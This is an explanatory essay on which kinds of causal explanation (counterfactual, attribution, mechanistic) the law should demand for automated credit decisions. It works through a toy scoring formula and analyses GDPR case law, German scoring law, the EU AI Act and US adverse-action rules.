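# What kind of causal explanation should the law require for AI decisions about people?

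## What it means to say why a system refused someone

Automated decision systems are computer programs that take data about a person and return either a decision or a score that someone else uses to decide. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to allocate benefits. Many use machine learning, in which a program derives its rule from past cases, and that rule can be too complicated for anyone to follow. Several laws give the person concerned (the decision subject) some claim to an explanation. They include the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, and the consumer credit statutes in the United States. These laws leave open what kind of statement counts as an explanation.

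Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the person's data that would have changed the decision. A feature attribution divides the model's output among the features, which are the items of data the model uses. A structural causal model is a set of equations describing how the person's circumstances depend on one another. A developer can also explain how the decision system itself works. All of these are causal in some sense, but they can lead the same refused applicant to take different steps.

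### One refused applicant

Suppose a lender uses a simple model with three features: yearly income and outstanding debt, both in thousands of euros, and the number of months since the last missed payment.

score = 2 × income − 4 × debt, plus 20 if at least 12 months have passed since the last missed payment

The lender approves applicants who score 40 points or more. A woman applies with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and a missed payment six months ago. She scores 60 − 40 + 0 = 20, and the lender refuses her.

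| Feature | Her value | Points | Value that alone would bring her to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | +60 | 40 |
| Debt | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Months since last missed payment | 6 | 0 | 12 |

Real credit models usually have more features and are harder to read. The toy model is useful because its whole formula is visible. If two people who know the formula still disagree about why the lender refused her, they must mean different things by "why". They might be asking what change would have altered the result, how much each factor contributed to it, or what process produced it.

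### What would have changed the result

The idea of a cause as a difference-maker goes back to Hume, and its best-known modern form is due to the philosopher David Lewis. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) began with the idea that the effect would not have happened without the cause, and gave a rule for judging such claims. "If A had been true, C would have been true" holds when some possible situation with both A and C is closer to the actual one than any situation with A but without C. To judge "had her debt been 5, the lender would have approved", we change the debt and keep her income, her payment record and the lender's formula the same. The formula then gives 60 − 20 = 40, so the claim is true. The matching claims about an income of 40 and about twelve months without a missed payment are also true.

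Debt fits Lewis's definition of a cause slightly awkwardly, because the definition concerns events that either occur or don't, and it isn't obvious what it would mean for her debt of 10 not to have occurred. The closest alternative might be a debt of 9.9, and the lender would still refuse her at that level. James Woodward's interventionist theory handles quantities better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E. An intervention is something like a clean experiment that changes C and affects E only through C. A good causal explanation then lets its reader work out how the effect would have differed across a range of values of the cause. Each row of the table does this for one value, and the formula does it for all of them, including combinations (an income of 35 with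 a debt of 7.5 would also have been enough).

Lewis chose not to address how people single out one of many causes as "the" cause, or the principal one, because it is abnormal, blameworthy or under somebody's control. He called the principles behind such choices "principles of invidious discrimination". Lawmakers do have to address them. US creditors must state the principal reasons for a refusal, but the applicant's three features rank equally under the difference-making test, since a change in any one of them could have closed the 20-point gap.

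### How much each factor contributed

Breaking the tie seems to require a measure of how much each feature counted. In the points column, her income added 60, her debt subtracted 40 and her payment record added nothing, though zero is a strange figure for a feature that could have won her the loan. An applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and a year without missed payments would score 80. That is 60 more than her score, and each feature accounts for 20 of the difference. Both calculations are correct, because a feature's contribution is always relative to some point of comparison, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

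Philosophers have run into the same trouble with contribution in general. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, compare at least seven kinds of measure and find that they give very different results. Suppose lightning strikes a tree and starts a forest fire. A measure of necessity ranks oxygen above the lightning, because no fire could have started without oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might well have started one without the lightning. A measure of how close each factor came to being sufficient ranks the lightning higher, because forests always contain oxygen but seldom burn. They conclude that causation of one particular event by another doesn't come in degrees at all, though they allow that general claims such as "smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity" may be legitimate. The effect often does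 come in degrees, so if two people tip toxic waste into a lake, one may have caused more of the pollution than the other.

If that is right, it limits what an attribution can explain. We can sensibly divide the applicant's score because it is a quantity, like the pollution, but her refusal is a yes-or-no matter, so her debt cannot have caused 40 percent of it. A lender who writes that debt made up "40 percent of the decision" is mistaking a share of the score for a share of the decision.

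### By what process it came about

In another tradition, explaining an outcome means describing what happened between the input and the outcome. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, described the aim of causal explanation as revealing the mechanisms beneath what people observe. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain end state from a certain starting state. If nobody can say what happens between one stage and the next, the explanation is incomplete. The paper discusses neurons and DNA and leaves open how far its account extends, but the account easily fits the lender's formula. The program doubles the income, subtracts four times the debt, checks whether twelve months have passed, adds nothing because only six have, compares 20 with 40 and issues a refusal.

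Someone can know which factors change a decision without knowing how the system reaches it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a randomised trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Similarly, an outsider who resubmitted a loan application a thousand times with altered numbers could chart which applicants get loans and still not know whether the system uses one formula or a vote among fifty.

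Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. Some hold that more relevant detail always makes it better, while critics reply that leaving detail out does no harm and sometimes helps. The dispute matters little for a three-feature formula but a great deal for a neural network with millions of parameters, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic would be accurate but useless to a human reader.

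A factor can also be one kind of cause without being the other. Suppose the lender had a separate rule against anyone who moved house in the past year, and the applicant moved in the spring. Then no single change would get her approved. With a debt of 5 she would still fail the address rule, and with a settled address she would still fail on her score. Yet something plainly produced the refusal. Cases like this have long been a problem for counterfactual theories. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall concludes that the word "cause" covers two distinct relations, which he calls dependence and production. He draws mostly on harder cases, in which one event stops another from preventing a third. On his view, an absence can be a cause in the sense of dependence but not production. The missed payment in the original example fits this rather well. The refusal depends on 20 points she did not get,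 which do not appear in a tally of the points she did get.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

The causes described so far are all inside the model. "Debt lowers the score" is true because the formula subtracts four points for each thousand euros owed. "Debt makes default more likely" is a claim about borrowers, and the formula is at best indirect evidence for it. The two claims are easy to confuse because a lender can say "we refused you because of your debt" and mean either.

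The applicant's missed payment may have lowered her score without making her more likely to default. Suppose she missed it because she fell ill, and the illness, which still limits her work, is what makes her a riskier borrower. The missed payment is then what Lewis calls an epiphenomenon, a side effect of the real cause. A barometer's reading similarly depends on the air pressure, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Deleting the missed payment from her file would raise her score to 40 but leave her risk of default unchanged. It would be true to say that the model refused her because of the missed payment, but false to say that the missed payment made her a worse risk. The model may still be a good one, because a side effect can be an excellent predictor.

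A factor can also affect a borrower's risk without affecting the lender's decision. Savings presumably protect a borrower against default, but the lender's formula doesn't include them. A letter that blamed the refusal on her lack of savings might be right about her risk, but it would give the wrong reason for the decision.

Changing the model's inputs also differs from changing the applicant's circumstances. Anyone can set the debt to 5 and hold the income at 30 by typing two numbers, but the applicant has to find 5,000 euros. If she sells the car that she drives to work and her income drops to 27, she scores 54 − 20 = 34, and the lender refuses her again. The statement "with a debt of 5 and everything else the same, you would have qualified" is still true of the model, but it assumes that her income stays at 30.

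A lender's model also predicts something different from what the lender cares about. Nobody can measure creditworthiness directly, so developers train the model on something they can record, such as payments missed within two years. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) lists notorious cases in which such a proxy diverged from what it was meant to represent, including the use of health costs to represent health needs. Even an accurate account of how each feature affected the predicted cost would not reveal that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

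### Faithful, intelligible, misleading

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model actually produced the decision. Faithfulness concerns only model causes, so the letter about savings is unfaithful, however sensible it is about borrowers. People's explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful too. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017), written for a Harvard working group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, notes that people are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons for their decisions after the fact. The same worry applies when a separate method computes a post-hoc explanation for a model that nobody can read.

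Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand an explanation and draw correct conclusions from it, so it depends on the reader. The formula is intelligible to anyone who can do the arithmetic. Huang and Grote cite the objection that most explanations of algorithms require statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which we can't assume the general public has. They think counterfactual explanations may avoid this problem, since children learn between the ages of five and twelve to reason about what might have been.

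An explanation can be misleading even if every sentence in it passes both tests, meaning that it can lead a reasonable reader to a false belief or a bad choice. Suppose the lender writes only, "With 5,000 euros less debt, you would have qualified." This is faithful and clear. But it may lead the applicant to spend 5,000 euros paying down her debt, when she could reach 40 points without paying anything by waiting six months, provided the rest of her file and the lender's rule stay the same. She may well also conclude that the lender had no problem with her payment record. Because she is confident that she understands the letter, she may not ask anyone about it, as she might have if it had confused her.

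### What the explanation is for

Most philosophers of explanation do not single out one kind as the right one. Salmon, despite his work on mechanisms, accepts two explanations of why a helium balloon moves forward in an aircraft cabin as the plane accelerates for take-off. One cites the air pressure that builds up at the back of the cabin, and the other cites Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to gravity. He thinks the choice between them depends on the audience, since a small boy holding the balloon would not understand the second. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that no theory of causation gives a complete analysis, though several yield useful concepts of cause. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes a similarly pluralist view of AI, with different types of explanation for different goals. The kind of explanation a lawmaker should require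 therefore depends on what the duty to explain is meant to achieve.

Doshi-Velez and Kortz, focusing mainly on US law, proposed that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a particular factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The first question concerns contribution, and the second concerns difference-making. The list omits process, which is odd because they define an explanation as a description of the process that led from the inputs to the conclusion. Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for.

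The most modest purpose is understanding. The applicant may want to know what happened to her, whether or not she can do anything about it, and an honest account of any of the three kinds would give her part of the answer.

Recourse requires more, because it means steps she can take to get a better decision in future, assuming the present one is correct. She needs to know what would change the decision, including world causes as well as model causes, as the sale of the car showed. She also needs the rule to stay the same. Woodward calls this property invariance. A spring obeys Hooke's law until someone stretches it too far, and the advice "get your income to 40" is good until the lender changes its formula.

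Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong in order to have it reversed. Huang and Grote define contestability as information sufficient for the subject of a decision to demand such a reversal. Suppose the applicant's last missed payment was really sixteen months ago and a credit agency recorded the wrong date. Her true score is 40, and the lender should have approved her. The letter about debt doesn't reveal this error. She needs to see the figure 6 in the lender's data, which a description of the process would include but a list of helpful changes might not.

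The remaining purpose is detecting error or discrimination in the system as a whole. Huang and Grote treat questions about the whole model as matters of justification, which puts the burden of showing that the model is reliable on its developers and users, whereas contestation leaves the decision subject to find the fault. Doshi-Velez and Kortz's question about similar cases belongs here too, and even a good letter about her own case won't let the applicant answer it. For example, if the twelve-month rule disproportionately disadvantages people with chronic illness, the evidence is in the records of many applicants, and somebody other than her has to examine them.

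## What European law requires to be explained

An applicant in the European Union who wants to know why a lender refused her can turn to three laws. The GDPR has governed all kinds of personal data since May 2018. The Consumer Credit Directive (*Directive (EU) 2023/2225*) governs loans to consumers, and its rules have applied since 20 November 2026. The *EU AI Act* regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Each law requires an explanation, but at different moments and from different companies.

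| Provision | When the duty arises | Who explains to whom | What they must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A computer alone takes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person asks | The company responsible for the data processing, to the person | The logic involved, and the significance and likely consequences for the person |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, and the consumer asks | The creditor, to the consumer | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |
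| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone uses the output of a listed high-risk system to take a significant decision, and the person considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The user of the system (the "deployer"), to the person | The role of the system in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A company supplies a high-risk system | The supplier (the "provider"), to the deployer | How to interpret the system's output and use it properly |

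None of these provisions mentions counterfactuals, attributions or any other form of explanation. Scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR created any duty to explain individual decisions.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. A lender who relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant get a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but recitals only help courts interpret a law and create no rights by themselves.

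In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted this right in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Articles 13 and 14 use the same phrase for notices that companies must give when they obtain the data, before any decision exists. The three concluded that the phrase could only refer to how the system works in general. On this reading the lender would have to tell the applicant that it scores people on income, debt and payment record,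 but would not have to explain her 20 points.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also from 2017. They argued that information is meaningful only if the recipient can use it, in particular to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining one of its decisions. If a rule always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who has the whole rule and her own data can work out why she got her result. This is true of the toy formula, but she could work out much less from the vague description in a typical privacy notice.

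The Court of Justice of the European Union ended the dispute in February 2025 (case C-203/22). Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a contract worth 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the GDPR by failing to give the customer meaningful information, or at least a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this finding asked the Court of Justice what the company should disclose. The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an explanation of how the decision was made in their case, and that the explanation must enable people to understand and challenge the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that a recital cannot create a right, but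 the judges found the right in Article 15, much as Selbst and Powles had proposed.

### When a credit score counts as the decision

Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau instead of calculating one. SCHUFA, the best-known German bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations. Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) describes how banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which answered that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

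In December 2023 the Court of Justice held (case C-634/21) that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party such as a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the credit bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would generally be unable to explain it because it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it.

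Whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score is a causal question, and the phrase leaves open which kind of cause matters. Suppose a bureau gives the applicant a score of 20 and the lender refuses everyone who scores below 40. The score is decisive on any view. Now suppose her recent move also rules her out, as in the earlier example. Even a perfect score would not have got her the loan, so the score was not decisive on a strict difference-making test. But the lender still consulted the score and acted on it, and "draws strongly" seems to describe the lender's practice more than what would have happened otherwise. It would also be odd if a lender could remove her right to an explanation by adding another ground for refusal.

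She must also show that the score was decisive, without access to the lender's files. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made this much easier, in four cases that consumers had brought against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25). If the bureau sends a score and a refusal follows directly, courts are to presume that the score was the cause. Hubrig calls this the "lightning-and-thunder rule". Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. Timing is weak evidence of causation, since the lender may have refused her for another reason. But the companies hold the better evidence, so it seems fair to leave them to produce it.

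The presumption only helps people who can point to a refusal. A few months earlier, on 11 June 2026, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had ruled that the possibility of harm alone doesn't give rise to the duty. In April 2021 a man had asked a credit bureau for the information due under Article 15, two years after a mail-order company looked up his credit rating. Such companies check ratings to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad rating could lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court thought this was enough, because the score was a decisive factor in how the bureau's clients treated people. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment because the lower court had not found that the company actually made a decision about this man, or that such a decision affected him.

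The German judges also made the fuller explanation depend on a concrete disadvantage. Hubrig objects that this reduces a right of self-determination to a way of limiting damage afterwards, because people can't find out how the score works until it has lost them a loan or a flat. The courts' reading has a reasonable basis in the text, because Article 15(1)(h) refers expressly to the decisions covered by Article 22. But Hubrig's objection is strong if the purpose of explanation is to find faults in the whole system, because people who suspect a fault have to wait until it harms them. According to Rijo, the judges even questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the bureau calculates only for consumers themselves. Somebody who checks her own score before applying for a mortgage may therefore have no right under the GDPR to know how it was calculated.

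In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that people could learn about the system in advance but had no right to an explanation of a particular decision. For requests under Article 15, the German and Austrian courts now take almost the opposite position.

### What the explanation has to contain

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires the company to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used, and how. Handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step of the computation is not enough, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

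That last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, though the judges didn't use the term. They said only that such information *could* be appropriate, whereas describing the procedure and principles is an obligation. The applicant couldn't tell from the one-line letter about her debt that the lender also used her income and the date of her last missed payment. A counterfactual may be a useful part of a lawful explanation, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

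The word "actually" also, in effect, requires the explanation to be faithful. If a post-hoc explanation names debt as the main ground when the model's output depended mainly on the missed payment, the lender has not described the procedure it actually applied, however clear the letter is.

The German court described the duty differently. According to Rijo's summary of the written reasons, where a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. These types include past payment defaults, recent credit activity, the use of credit and the length of the person's credit history. The four claimants had received letters in 2023 that gave a risk rating for each type, but they still lacked an explanation of where the ratings came from and how much each one counted.

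Quite different statements would meet this demand, although it sounds like one for a feature attribution. Our lender could make a general statement to the applicant, that a thousand euros of debt counts twice as much as a thousand euros of income. Or it could make a personal one, that her income added 60 points, her debt took away 40 and her payment record added nothing. Debt looks like the most important factor in the general statement, while income looks most important in the personal one. The judges did not settle how precise the weights must be. They set aside the rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden, which must now examine each score. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

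So neither court has chosen a form. In the toy case a lender could satisfy both of them in a few lines:

> We scored you on your income (30), your debt (10) and the months since your last missed payment (6). Your income gave you 60 points and your debt took away 40. You did not receive the 20 points we give after 12 months without a missed payment. Your total was 20 points, and you needed 40.

This letter gives both an attribution and an account of the process, and she can work out the counterfactuals from it if she also learns the points per thousand euros. The lender can write it only because the model is readable. If a model combines hundreds of features whose effects depend on one another, the lender has to simplify, and the more it simplifies, the harder it is to claim that the letter describes what the model did.

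### Germany's new scoring law

German legislators have gone further towards prescribing a form. A new section of the Federal Data Protection Act, § 37a, took effect on 20 November 2026. The text appears in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the parliament's legal affairs committee. Anyone who produces a score of this kind must, on request, tell the person:

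- which of her data and which criteria went into it
- the weighting of the categories of criteria, and of the individual criteria, that influence the score most
- how informative the particular score is
- which scores the company has produced and who received them

As worded, this duty doesn't depend on a prior refusal, so it may fill much of the gap Hubrig complains about, at least for credit scores in Germany. The section also bans several kinds of input, including age, sex and address data. These bans protect people whether or not they ask for an explanation.

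Of these provisions, the duty to disclose weights comes closest to requiring an attribution, but it has the same ambiguity as the court's wording. "Weighting" could mean the general coefficients or each criterion's share of this person's score. The requirement to state how informative the score is goes beyond all the usual candidate explanations, because no breakdown of the applicant's 20 points would tell her how often people with 20 points repay their loans.

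Even a full list of weights would leave some natural questions unanswered. SCHUFA began moving to a new scoring model in the spring of 2026, and vzbv examined complaints that reached German consumer advice centres between March and May. People reported that their rating had fallen although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One man with more than 300,000 euros in accessible funds and no debts objected to his score of 695. Another complained that consumers couldn't see which specific factors had led to the change, or how they could improve the score. The weights in the new model might help him improve it. They wouldn't explain the drop if his data had stayed the same and SCHUFA had changed the formula. For that he would need a comparison of the two models, and neither the Luxembourg wording nor § 37a clearly entitles him to one. (The advice centres record such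 cases because they are striking, so the report can't tell us how common they are.)

### Explanation against trade secrets

Companies have usually resisted these requests by citing trade secrets, and for a long time this worked in Germany. In 2014, under the data protection law of the time, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA could keep secret its score formula, the weights of the formula's elements and the way it formed comparison groups (Blasek 2025). The court gave this secrecy precedence over the consumer's interest in transparency.

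Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company that regards some of the information as a trade secret can no longer simply withhold it. It must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also said that member states may not have a rule that excludes access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In October 2026 the German judges followed that ruling and rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would expose a protected algorithm. A bureau may still ask a court to protect particular details. The duty to disclose weights in § 37a also contains no express exception for trade secrets, though companies may well argue that one applies anyway.

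How much a company reveals depends partly on the form of the explanation. The letter above practically reveals the lender's weights, since 60 points for an income of 30 means two points per thousand euros. Counterfactuals for a simple model reveal almost as much. If the applicant learns that an income of 40 would have been enough, and that a debt of 5 would have been enough too, she can infer that 5,000 euros of debt count as much as 10,000 euros of income. Other refused applicants could soon work out most of the rest by comparing letters. In a complicated model, a single counterfactual reveals very little about the rule as a whole, which protects the company but also means that the applicant learns very little about the procedure.

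Review by a court or authority helps people who are already in a legal dispute. It does much less for someone who has lost a phone contract costing 10 euros a month, because they will rarely think a legal dispute worth starting. Most people therefore depend on the explanation the company sends when they first ask.

### The lender's own duty

The European Union's directive on consumer credit avoids most of the argument about when the duty to explain arises, because the duty applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing. A creditor can't escape it by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation, and the applicant doesn't have to prove that the score was decisive. The duty falls on the creditor even if a bureau calculated the score, so the applicant knows whom to ask, though the creditor will then need the bureau's help to answer her.

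The explanation must be clear and comprehensible and must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. It is part of a right to human intervention, which also lets the applicant express her point of view and ask the creditor to review the assessment and the decision. This ties the explanation more closely to contesting the decision than the GDPR does, which affects what a useful explanation would contain. Article 18 requires creditors to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, so an explanation that shows the applicant that the creditor had the wrong date for her missed payment gives her a reason to ask for a review.

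The mention of "risks" is unusual. The directive doesn't define the word here, but the obvious risk of automated scoring is that the score is wrong about the person. Counterfactuals and attributions both take the model as given, so neither could show her that error.

If the creditor turns her down, it must tell her without delay. It must also tell her, where this applies, that the assessment was automated, that she has a right to a human assessment and how she can contest the decision. This notice doesn't have to contain reasons, so she gets an explanation only if she asks for one. According to the German government's account in the Bundestag report, the directive generally doesn't allow member states to make consumer protection stricter or laxer than it provides for.

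### Whether the AI Act's right applies yet

Article 86 of the AI Act covers both decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk system and those a computer makes alone. It requires an explanation of the "main elements of the decision", which resemble the principal reasons required by US credit law, and of the "role of the AI system", which concerns process. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters less to a refused borrower than to, say, a job applicant whom a human recruiter rejected after looking at an AI ranking.

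It also applies only to AI systems, and the toy formula may not be one. The definition, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A formula that a bank employee wrote by hand would probably fall outside it, though using one is plainly automated processing under the GDPR and the credit directive.

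Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general date of application. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems of the kind used in credit and recruitment to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the regulation doesn't amend it. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* also notes that obligations the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

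Article 86 may not do much yet, for two reasons. First, it concerns high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, although Article 86 refers to the systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. The second reason is more serious. Under the new Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market before the date for Chapter III, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. If that date is 2 December 2027, every scoring system in use today predates it, and on a literal reading no lender yet has to explain anything under Article 86. Public authorities would have until August 2030. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital behind it refers to giving *providers* enough time, and a deployer can explain a decision without redesigning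 anything. But until December 2027, a refused applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR and the credit directive.

Article 13 is in Chapter III, so it has certainly been postponed. Once it applies, it will require suppliers to give a bank that buys a scoring system instructions for interpreting the output, including, where applicable, information that helps to explain it. It gives the applicant no claim of her own. If Article 86 already applies, deployers must give explanations before the Act requires their suppliers to provide the material for them.

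### The proposal to change Article 22

The regulation of July 2026 did not change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A separate proposal, which the European Commission published in November 2025, would rewrite the opening of Article 22. At present, a lender can rely on the contract exception only if the automated decision is "necessary", and companies and regulators disagree about whether it can be necessary when a human could have made the decision. The proposal would allow the automated decision even in that case. It would also replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. Germany's scoring law, in force since November 2026, still refers to Article 22 in its existing form.

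If the proposal became law as drafted, more lenders could leave refusals entirely to a computer. The duty in Article 15(1)(h) would then cover more decisions, because it applies to exactly the decisions that a computer takes alone.

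## What US credit law requires to be explained

In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the lender's reasons, whether a computer or a loan officer made the decision. This right comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or income from public assistance. The right applies to any "adverse action", which includes refusing new credit, closing an account, worsening the terms of an existing account and refusing to raise a credit limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, sets out the details in Regulation B. Under section 1002.9, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either state its reasons or tell her how to get them.

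The reasons a lender gives must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. For our applicant, the lender couldn't lawfully give "You scored 20 points and needed 40" as its only explanation, even though the statement is true.

### What Congress wanted from the notice

Congress added the duty in 1976. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the purposes that a Senate report and later court rulings gave for it, one of which was to prevent discrimination. The Senate report called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct" to that aim, and two federal appeals courts later reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. This effect doesn't depend on whether the applicant reads the notice,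 because the lender has to put a reason in writing either way.

According to the Senate report, the reasons would also help applicants directly. Someone who knows why a lender refused her can try to improve her credit status, or can correct the lender if it acted on wrong or inadequate information. These two uses are now called recourse and contestation. Congress hoped for more competition between lenders too, presumably because informed applicants can shop around.

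One short letter therefore has to serve recourse, contestation and deterrence. The first two require different information, while deterrence mainly requires that the stated reason be the actual reason for the decision.

### How a lender picks the principal reasons

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the section, doesn't fix the number of reasons, but it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors (the regulation's word for features) that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors in that system. It must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the factor's connection to creditworthiness is unclear, as in the CFPB's example of the age of the applicant's car.

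These rules amount to a demand for faithfulness, so our lender couldn't blame the applicant's lack of savings.

The lender must still decide which factors were the principal ones, and the CFPB describes two acceptable methods. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a comparison group. The factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average are the principal reasons. The comparison group is all applicants in one method, and applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark in the other. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one.

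This is a feature attribution with a choice of two official baselines. The first compares her with all applicants, and the second with those who were only just approved. Because the choice of baseline can change which factor ranks first, two lenders using the same formula could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons. Neither method checks whether changing the factor would have got her the loan.

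Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score. This holds for the toy formula and for traditional scorecards, which add up points for each answer. In many machine-learning models, the effect of debt depends on income and dozens of other features, so there is no separate debt score to compare with an average. The lender first has to construct one, and the CFPB's interpretation doesn't describe how.

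The interpretation is more definite about decisions made in stages. If a lender combines a scoring system with an employee's judgement, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If it refuses people automatically because of, say, a past bankruptcy, it must name that fact. In the earlier variation, the lender also rejects anyone who moved house in the past year. If it checked addresses first and stopped there, it would have to name the applicant's recent move and would have no scored factors to report. She might wait a year, apply again and find that her score is too low as well. A lender that calculated the score first and stopped there would name debt or another scored factor, and she wouldn't hear about the address rule. In such cases the lender must give the reason it used to refuse her, even though removing that reason wouldn't have changed the result.

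### The notice she would receive

Suppose our applicant applies to an American lender with the same figures, now in thousands of dollars, and the lender's comparison picks out her debt and her payment record. Apart from some standard wording about discrimination, the lender could lawfully write no more than this:

> We are unable to approve your application. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Outstanding debt
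> - Months since last missed payment

The notice can give so little detail because the CFPB's interpretation doesn't make a lender explain in what way a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence", for instance, instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant can guess that a lender who lists debt thought she had too much of it, but if the factor is the age of a car, she might not know whether the lender thought it too old or too new.

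The notice is a poor guide to what she should do next. It doesn't tell her that either a debt of 5 or twelve months without a missed payment would have been enough. A reader who sees two reasons will probably assume that she has to fix both. The letter that could satisfy the European courts would tell her much more, because it would include her data, her points and the pass mark.

The notice is somewhat better at helping her spot errors. Suppose again that her last missed payment was sixteen months ago and a credit agency recorded the wrong date. A letter that mentioned only debt would give her no reason to suspect an error, whereas this one at least mentions the payment record. But it doesn't show the figure 6. She knows she missed a payment once, so she may conclude that the lender considers sixteen months too recent.

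### The credit bureau's part

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) fills some of this gap. A lender must tell the applicant if it relied on information from outside its own files and the application. If the information came from a credit report, she has a right to get the report and dispute errors in it. She would find the wrong date if she checked the report.

If the lender used a credit score in refusing her, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. The CFPB says that disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy the ECOA duty. They explain why a bureau's model gave her a low score, but the lender may have refused her for another reason, such as her income, which the bureau doesn't see.

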